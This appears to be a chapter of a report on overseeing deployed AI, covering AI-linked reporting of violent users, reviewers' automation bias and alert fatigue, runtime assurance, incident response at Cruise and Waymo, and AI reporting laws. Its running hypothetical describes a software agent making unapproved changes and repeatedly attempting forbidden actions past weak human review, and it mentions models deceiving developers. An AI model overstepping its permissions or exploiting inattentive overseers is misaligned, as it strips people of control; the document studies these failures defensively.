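Geist, in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that a duty to report users at a lower threshold would encourage companies to watch private conversations more closely. The same standard could spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online. If the bar is too low, he argues, users could face police investigations "or worse". He would require companies to publish their standards and how many disclosures they make each year, and would add common rules if those standards proved too strict. Bruno (2026), in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?*, agrees that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but adds that the public can't tell whether a secret threshold works.

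The arithmetic supports their concern about false reports. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of the 100, along with one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 10,000 innocent people. Reviewers then decide whom to report.

| | Strict bar | Lower bar |
|---|---|---|
| Planners reported | 70 | 85 |
| Innocent people reported | 100 | 1,000 |
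| Share of reports that are correct | 41% | 8% |

The lower bar catches 15 more planners but also 900 more innocent people, or 60 for each extra planner. The number of innocent people caught for each attack prevented is higher, because not everyone who plans an attack carries it out and the police can't stop everyone they hear about. If one planner in ten would attack and the police would stop half of those reported, the lower bar would catch 1,200 more innocent people for each extra attack prevented.

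What happens to those people matters as much as how many there are. Mint reports that OpenAI's legal team argued for more privacy at the company's 2025 meeting. OpenAI has also said that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. People who fear being reported may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, including some whom it could have directed to help. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes how users objected when the company disclosed that it scans conversations and may pass some to the police.

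These cases can be hard to judge even afterwards. A teenager in Texas spent hours at a time role-playing a shooting of his classmates, and he uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders chose not to report him, and employees know of no violence by him since. He may have been acting out a harmless fantasy, or he may have posed a real danger that passed for other reasons. The company did report a student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting.

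The best answer to both sides may be more options between a ban and a call to the police. A trained counsellor or a parent can sometimes check on a teenager with less harm than armed officers would cause. But such a channel has to work, and Raj describes a test of one in *OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*. Researchers from Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's online safety, posed as teenagers and discussed suicide, self-harm and eating disorders with ChatGPT. They linked more than a dozen new accounts to "parents" who should have received alerts. No alerts arrived within an hour, and only four arrived during several weeks of wider testing, some hours or days late.

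OpenAI replied that much of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). It had told the researchers that alerts can arrive only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. That could explain the missing alerts in the first hour, but the researchers say they also tested accounts that had been linked for longer. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account during a crisis would not expect to wait three hours for protection.

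### An untested duty to warn

British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in California on 21 September 2026. Their main claim relies on *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California Supreme Court ruling about a psychotherapist whose patient had threatened someone (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). No court has applied the duty from that ruling to an AI company. The province asserts that one call to the police "could have prevented the tragedy", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. A call might have done so, depending on what the police would have found eight months before the attack and what the law would have let them do.

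By 19 November there were 41 lawsuits over the shooting, and OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss all of them. The company argues that it had no duty to warn anyone, that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and that the US Constitution protects conversations with a chatbot as free speech.

OpenAI's lawyers are also trying to keep the thousands of messages between the shooter and ChatGPT sealed. CityNews' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reports that the company is challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over information about its policies and its applications' exchanges with the shooter. Without those records, outsiders can't judge whether the reviewers misapplied the bar in June 2025 or applied it correctly and the bar was too high.

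## How well people perform as a safeguard

A person who checks an AI system is a barrier, like a permission check or a rollback, and the deployer can measure how often that person makes errors. In the invented hospital, the model flags 16 of the 20 septic patients each day. If nurses act on 90% of those alerts, they catch 14.4 of the 20. If they act on 60%, they catch 9.6, even though the model has not changed. That loss of 4.8 patients a day is almost as large as the loss from the lactate fault, which cuts the number caught from 14.4 to 9 when nurses still act on 90% of alerts.

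The hospital also needs to know how often its reviewers reject what they should. An engineer who approves every change the software agent requests is no barrier. The supplier earlier assumed that the reviewer misses 30% of harmful changes, which gave a 0.006 probability of lasting harm after a failed permission check. If he misses all of them, the probability is 0.2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.02, more than three times as high.

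### Over-reliance on the system's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's recommendation despite evidence against it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested for it in 27 radiologists, in an experiment that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and for each one they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

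| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

No patient's care depended on the answers, and real products are wrong much less often, so the figures don't apply directly to a clinic. But radiologists may trust a system that is seldom wrong even more than they trusted this one. The comparison doesn't show how well the radiologists would have rated the same 12 mammograms on their own.

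The absence of an alert can mislead people too. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors. Suppose a similar effect occurs in the hypothetical hospital, where nurses would notice 70% of unflagged septic patients without the model but only 40% once they trust it. On a normal day, with four septic patients unflagged, they notice 1.6 on average instead of 2.8. After the lactate fault, with ten unflagged, they notice four instead of seven.

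Experience seems to help people resist an AI's mistakes. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans. When the AI marked a false finding, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It stayed at 63% for very experienced readers, but each group's figure is based on only 30 readings.

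Training may not be enough to protect people from wrong AI advice. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy could consult a language model on six written cases. Those who were given deliberately wrong advice on three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm. In another experiment, wrong advice misled physicians about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI, which suggests that part of the problem is how people take advice in general.

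### Rare faults and lost vigilance

People are also poor at watching for rare events. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. The volunteers began to miss more of the jumps within the first half hour.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they aren't tired. In a 2005 study, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners search bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in 100 did. In 2013 Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect in a clinic. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists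 later read the same 100 cases in a single session, so that half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

Making a system safer can therefore make its reviewer less effective. If ten in every 100 changes the agent requests are harmful, and the engineer performs like Wolfe's volunteers, 1.6 harmful changes get through. If the supplier improves the agent so that only one in 100 is harmful, 0.3 get through. The improvement is still worthwhile, but although the agent requests a tenth as many harmful changes, the number that get through falls only by a factor of about five.

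### Alert fatigue and waved-through actions

When most alerts are false, people respond to fewer of them, a pattern known as alert fatigue. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. In 2017 Jessica Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary-care clinicians and found that their likelihood of accepting a reminder fell by 30% with each further reminder during the same patient's visit. The study was observational, so patients who triggered many reminders may have differed in other ways.

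A high override rate doesn't prove that staff are ignoring danger. Karen Nanji and colleagues examined drug alerts for outpatients in 2014 and judged about half of the overrides appropriate. In the invented hospital, 48 of the 64 daily alerts are false, so perfect nurses would override 75% of them and treat all 16 septic patients. Nurses who overrode 75% of alerts at random would treat only four. The hospital can tell good judgment from random overriding only by checking what happened to the patients whose alerts were overridden.

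Approval requests from software agents pose the same problem. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. A month earlier, it reported that new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

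Experienced users seem to stop checking each step and instead watch the work, stepping in when something looks wrong. This may be a sensible use of attention when they can easily restore the software. It is much riskier with a live clinical system, where one wrong action can do harm before anyone interrupts. Some agents also act faster than a person can follow.

Anthropic's figures don't show how many harmful actions users stopped, and an approval rate can't show it either. Suppose the hospital's engineer gets 200 requests a month, two of them harmful. His approval rate is 99% if he catches both and approves the rest, and 100% if he approves everything without reading it.

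### Loss of skill

People may also get worse at a task when a machine does part of it for them. The main clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

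The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

Critics have pointed to other possible causes. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients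 from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed.

Two results in the study are also reasons for caution. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the original 28.4%, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could have lowered the second-period rates both with and without AI.

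A Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill among doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured skill by counting the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

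| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The only significant change was the temporary improvement among inexperienced doctors. These doctors were learning during the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out an effect nearly as large as the Polish one. The designs also differ, because the Polish doctors switched between AI and no AI from day to day, while the Norwegians worked without it for a longer period. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the tool is gone.

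In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may reasonably shift their attention to other parts of the examination when software reliably does one part. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the software is absent or wrong. In the invented hospital, nurse-led screening is the fallback whenever someone switches off the sepsis model. If nurses have lost the habit of looking for sepsis, they will catch fewer patients than the hospital's planners assume.

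### Whether people and AI do better together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

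When people were better than the AI, the combination of the two did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the analysis showed both patterns with the same set-up.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

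Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is how most human oversight works.

The finding might have been out of date, since *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the loss was no longer detectable in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The same team has since repeated the work for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed errors the agents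 made.

Results were better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind and found no significant benefit. The 2026 analysis did find one, but the studies differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested whether the AI's stated confidence also matters. Participants worked with AIs that were each correct 66% of the time but differed in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better the separation, the more often the person and AI together outperformed either alone. A confidence score may therefore help only if it is low when the AI is wrong.

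A hospital can't decide from these averages alone whether to keep a human reviewer. They mostly measure accuracy on ordinary cases, while the reviewer's most important job may be to stop a rare disaster. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if he stops the agent from disabling the sepsis warnings, so the hospital has to measure separately how well reviewers stop such actions.

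### Who takes the blame

If people fail at oversight in predictable ways, a rule that requires human oversight may protect the company more than the public. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator in such cases a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's account, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and its makers.

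A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in March 2018 while the safety driver was looking at her phone. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver's distraction was the probable cause, and also faulted Uber for weak oversight of its drivers and for doing too little about automation complacency. The driver could have braked, but Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one, leaving her alone with a long, monotonous watching task that people are known to do badly.

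Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that requiring oversight makes flawed algorithms seem acceptable. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that using one is appropriate at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works.

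*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) shares the concern about people who have responsibility without the means to prevent harm, but argues that well-designed oversight can work. It divides oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a nurse questions an alert. Systemic oversight looks for patterns across many cases and changes the system or the way people use it. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. Detecting a pattern such as the lactate fault is a job for systemic oversight, so it would be unfair to blame a nurse for missing it.

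The framework also gives five conditions for useful oversight, which the table applies to two people in the running example.

| Condition | Nurse after the lactate fault | Engineer asked to approve a live change |
|---|---|---|
| The information is available | No, her screen doesn't show that the result is missing | Yes, if the request shows the old and new codes |
| The person can notice it | Unlikely, because fewer alerts look like a quiet day | Harder after dozens of harmless requests |
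| The person can interpret it | Only if she knows that the model needs lactate | Only if he knows which codes the sepsis model uses |
| The person is able to act | She can examine patients but not repair the feed | He can refuse the change |
| The action is practical | Extra checks on every patient need extra staff | Refusal causes only a delay |

Gaube and colleagues applied their template for describing oversight to four fields, including hiring and air traffic control. In the hiring case, they found that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can expose gaps on paper, but not that it reduces harm. The Swedish mammography trial is better evidence that a careful arrangement can work. According to Sánchez, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under ordinary double reading, with 98.5% specificity in both. However, the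 trial tested the whole arrangement and did not measure how well radiologists caught the software's mistakes.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act says that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. The provider has to build in suitable measures where technically feasible, or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

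- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Omnibus postponed both articles along with the other central rules for high-risk systems.

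The law therefore covers much of what Elish and Green worry about, including whether overseers have real authority. But it sets no acceptable error rate for overseers and doesn't expressly require anyone to measure how often they err. A provider could try to meet the duty on automation bias with a warning or a course, and the trial of trained physicians suggests that awareness alone may not prevent the bias.

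### Measures that might help

Planted test cases can measure a reviewer's error rate just as they measure a monitor's. Airports use threat image projection, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells screeners afterwards whether they caught them. The mammogram study by Evans and colleagues also used planted cases. Planted cases may also improve performance by making targets less rare. In a laboratory study published in 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of searching with many targets and full feedback reduced misses in later searches where targets were rare.

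The invented hospital could plant 50 harmful change requests among the agent's real ones over several months and set the live system to block them even if the engineer approves them. If he rejects 40, his true detection rate is probably between 67% and 89%. Replacing the supplier's assumed 30% miss rate with the measured 20% would lower the estimated probability of lasting harm from 0.006 to 0.004. The measured rate applies only while the planting continues, because he may become less watchful when it stops. On the wards, a fake alert could draw a nurse away from a sick patient, so the hospital should run those tests as drills with extra staff on duty.

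Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has mixed results. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar techniques on 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The techniques reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants disliked them. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who gave a provisional answer first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Deciding first may therefore make people more reluctant to change their minds without helping them tell good advice from bad.

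It also leaves room for over-reliance. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* judged mammograms alone and then reassessed them with AI. When they changed only their confidence, they said it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. The method has another advantage for the software agent, because the engineer is less likely to repeat the monitor's errors if he records his decision before he reads its verdict.

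Ancker's results support limiting workload, though they don't show what the limit should be. A hospital could start by removing repeated alerts for the same patient, then check whether nurses act on more of the correct alerts. It also has to count the patients whose alerts it removed, because having fewer alerts doesn't make the ward safer if the removed ones were correct.

Practice without the tool has less direct support. Van de Sande and colleagues propose regular work or simulation with the AI switched off, and separate audits of performance with and without it. There is indirect evidence from aviation in a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, in which 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land much more often, generally flew more precisely than long-haul pilots. For sepsis, clinicians can practice in simulation or on past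 records, so that no alerts about real patients are withheld.

The evidence for giving reviewers real power to stop a system comes mainly from accidents and from reasoning about incentives. In reactions collected by Science Media Centre Spain, Allan Tucker of Brunel University of London points out that an expert who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend the decision, so agreeing may feel safer. A hospital can reduce that pressure by treating a reasonable stop that proves unnecessary as part of the job. It should also test the power in a drill, by asking a night-shift nurse to switch off the sepsis model and timing how long it takes for patients to get nurse-led screening.

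## Stopping, repairing and reporting

After a nurse or engineer stops a system, the hospital still has to care for its patients, find out what went wrong and decide when to switch the system back on. The table lists the usual steps for two faults in the running example: the changed lactate code and an unapproved change by the software agent.

| Step | Sepsis model | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
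| Contain | Warn the wards; freeze other laboratory software changes | Withdraw the agent's credentials |
| Move to a safe state | Nurses screen every patient | Engineers restore the last approved codes and do the agent's work by hand |
| Preserve records | Copy the results as sent and as received, the scores and the settings | Copy the log, the agent's memory and its permissions |
| Find the cause | Replay stored results in a test copy | Work out why the permission check failed |
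| Repair | Map the new code; make the model's owner approve laboratory changes | Mend the check; narrow the permissions |
| Prove the repair | Confirm that results arrive and that misses fall back to about four a day | Repeat the forbidden request, with variations |
| Return to service | One ward, then the rest | Test copy, then minor tasks, then live changes |

Containment comes first because it takes minutes and needs no diagnosis. The clinical IT lead can warn the wards before knowing why results have stopped arriving. A safe state, in which the system does no further harm, takes longer to reach because it usually needs staff.

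Someone should copy the records before the repair begins, because restarting an agent can erase its working memory and restoring an old code table overwrites the faulty one. Sidhu and colleagues distinguish technical records, such as the agent's actions and changes to its permissions, from organisational ones, such as documented safeguards and approval routes. In the lactate case, investigators would find the unknown code in the technical records, but they would need the organisational records to learn that nobody was required to tell the model's owner about new laboratory software. Article 73 of the EU AI Act also requires a provider to inform the authorities before altering a system in ways that could affect a later investigation.

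To confirm the cause, the hospital can correct the lactate code in stored results and run them through a test copy of the model. If the copy flags 16 of each day's 20 septic patients instead of 10, the wrong code explains the fall. The replay can also help septic patients the model missed, because some will still be on the wards. If the fault lasted two days, the replay should produce about 28 new alerts, 12 of them for these patients.

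### Michigan's sepsis alerts in April 2020

In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI withdrew the first Epic sepsis model and switched off its alerts. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues explained in a 2021 letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising spurious alerts.

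Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues later measured the problem at 24 hospitals. As the pandemic arrived, patient numbers fell by 35% but daily alerts rose by 43%. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

A rise like that does harm even if the model catches as many septic patients as before. Suppose false alerts in the invented hospital rise from 48 to 120 a day. Together with the 16 correct alerts, that gives the single reviewer 136 cases a day. Reviewing them takes up 94% of the day, and the average wait for review rises from 8 minutes to nearly three hours.

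Michigan probably gave up little by stopping the alerts. Of 2,552 septic patients in the hospital's earlier data, the model had flagged only 183 whom doctors had not already treated promptly. A hospital with a better model would lose more. The letter doesn't report how Michigan's patients fared without the alerts. Even so, the committee was right not to wait for firm evidence, since the 24-hospital study didn't come out until November 2021, a year and a half after the decision.

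### Runtime assurance

A hospital can take hours to organise nurse-led screening as a fallback, but a car or an aircraft may need to switch to its fallback within a second. Runtime assurance automates this switch. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, called Simplex, in the 1990s, and the standards body ASTM International published a runtime assurance standard for uncrewed aircraft in 2017.

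A complex controller that nobody can fully verify does the normal work while a monitor watches the state of the system. If the system gets close to an unsafe state, the monitor switches control to a simpler backup that engineers can verify.

The monitor has to act while the simpler controller can still prevent the accident. Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 15 metres a second (54 km/h), the switch takes half a second, and the emergency brake slows the car by 5 metres a second every second. The distance it needs is

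$$15 \times 0.5 + \frac{15^2}{2 \times 5} = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 \text{ metres}$$

The monitor must therefore take over while the obstacle is at least 30 metres away. If it takes over at 20 metres, the car still hits the obstacle at 10 metres a second. But taking over too early makes the car brake unnecessarily, which can also cause accidents.

US F-16 fighters have had a system of this kind since 2014. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, software rolls it upright and pulls up. The pilot is the complex controller here. The designers made the software wait until the last moment, partly because pilots fly low on purpose and would resent a system that kept interrupting them.

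For the sepsis model, the simpler controller could be a fixed score based on pulse, temperature, breathing and blood pressure. The monitor would switch to this score when fewer than 95% of lactate results arrive. The score must not use lactate, or the same fault would disable both it and the model. It might miss more patients than the model does when the model is working normally.

Runtime assurance suits a language agent less well. For most of an agent's tasks, no simple program can take over and finish the work, so the fallback is usually to stop and call an engineer. The monitor can also only guard against dangers it can measure. It can measure the distance to an obstacle, but not whether 400 changed codes will mislead another program. The guarantee also depends on accurate sensors, since a monitor that reads 40 metres when the true distance is 20 will act too late.

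### Systems with no harmless off state

An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and nobody can safely switch off a ventilator while a patient depends on it. Even stopping a car may cause harm. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road and held up traffic. Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. So many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late. Stopping was a reasonable safe state for one car, but a poor one when the same problem affected many cars at once.

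Stopping the software agent halfway through a task can also do harm. Suppose an engineer has approved a change to 400 laboratory codes and then has to withdraw the agent's credentials after it has changed 250. The sepsis model now gets some results under old codes and some under new ones. If the agent makes the changes in a database transaction, either all 400 take effect or none do, so the engineer can stop it partway and the old codes stay in place. But a transaction can't undo an email to a ward, so the agent should leave such actions until the end.

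A safe state may also have a time limit. If nurses screen all 500 patients once a day and spend five minutes on each, screening takes about 42 hours of work a day, or nearly two extra nurses around the clock. The hospital might manage that for a weekend with borrowed staff. Its plan should state how long the safe state can last and what the hospital will do after that.

### Cruise after the October 2023 crash

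On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and began to pull over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, dragging her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

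Pulling over was meant to bring the Cruise car to a safe state, but it injured the pedestrian further. The manoeuvre makes sense after a minor collision but is dangerous when the software has lost track of a pedestrian. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay where they were after such a crash.

Cruise also gave regulators an incomplete account. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Staff planned to disclose it by playing a video, but a poor internet connection interrupted the video in some meetings, and nobody described the dragging aloud. Cruise's early written reports to the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) also omitted it. The law firm blamed poor leadership and an "us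 versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators in the meetings.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, citing both the safety of the cars and misrepresentation by the company. Cruise halted its driverless service across the country two days later. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December. The omission gave regulators a second reason to suspend Cruise, though nobody can say how the company would have fared if it had given a full account on the first day. A first report should state the worst known fact in writing, even if the explanation is not ready.

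### Testing whether a repair worked

Cruise estimated that, without the repair, a similar crash might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary driving can hardly test a repair for a failure this rare. If a failure hasn't occurred in $n$ miles, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. Cruise would have needed 30 million miles without a repeat to show that the rate was below one in 10 million, but its cars had driven only about five million without a human driver. So a company has to replay the accident in simulation, vary the details and check that the new software responds safely each time. By contrast, the invented hospital needs only 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about nine days' work, to show that its agent's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

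Waymo's recall of December 2025 involved a more frequent fault, in which its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, but none had to go to a garage because Waymo had already sent out a software update in November. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations between the start of the school year in August and 20 November, about one and a half a week. At that rate, even if the update did nothing, there would be a 23% chance of a week without a violation and a 5% chance of two in a row. School holidays can't be used to test the update, because the buses aren't running. The district reported further violations after the update, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation in January 2026.

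With still more events, an analyst can estimate a trend. Pan and colleagues did this for 479 disengagements by four companies testing automated cars on California's roads between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is an exit from autonomous mode, for example because the safety driver takes over. It isn't a crash. For each company they fitted the model

$$\text{expected events in month } t = \text{miles driven} \times e^{\alpha + \beta t}$$

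Here $\alpha$ sets the starting rate per mile and $\beta$ the monthly trend. A negative $\beta$ means the cars disengaged less often per mile over time. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the published estimates.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
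| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate, because it drove by far the most miles. Its rate also seemed to be falling. In the simplest version of the model, which assumes that disengagements occur independently, Waymo's $\beta$ was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, a borderline sign of improvement.

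But Waymo's disengagements came in clusters. If events are independent, the variance of the monthly counts should equal their average. Waymo's variance was 2.03 times the average, perhaps because one fault or one difficult route produced several disengagements in the same month. Its 224 events therefore provide roughly as much information as 110 independent ones. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 2.03 raises it to 0.016, and the apparent improvement is no longer distinguishable from chance. Cruise and Pony AI still show improvement after the same correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress.

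The same correction matters for the hospital's agent. Suppose the gate normally blocks ten forbidden changes a month, engineers rewrite the agent's instructions, and the next month it blocks four. If the attempts are independent, chance would produce four or fewer in 3% of months. If they come in pairs, because the agent usually tries twice, the gate blocked two pairs instead of the normal five. Chance would produce two or fewer pairs in 12% of months, so the engineers need another month or two of data.

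They should also compare the new rate with the long-run rate, not just with the month before. Organisations tend to make repairs after an unusually bad month, and the next month is likely to be better whatever they do.

A falling disengagement rate is limited evidence of safety. Safety drivers decide when to take over, so the count leaves out dangerous driving that nobody interrupted, and a company can lower it by choosing easier routes. Cruise had one of the clearest improvements in these data, and four years later one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Pan and colleagues warn against pooling disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more serious. A two-year trend also doesn't show whether any particular repair worked. To test repairs, Pan and colleagues recommend recording the software version with every failure and comparing the rates before and after each change. They would also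 count retraining and tighter permissions as repairs.

### Four reporting laws

The law may require an organisation to report a failure that harms people outside it, or that could harm people elsewhere. The table compares three AI laws with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance whether or not AI is involved.

| Law | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
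|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
| California, SB 53 | Developer of a frontier model | Death or injury after loss of control or tampering with or theft of the model's weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
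| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of a frontier model | The same as in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | A major incident, judged by several thresholds | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major and 24 hours of becoming aware; update within 72 hours; final report a month later |

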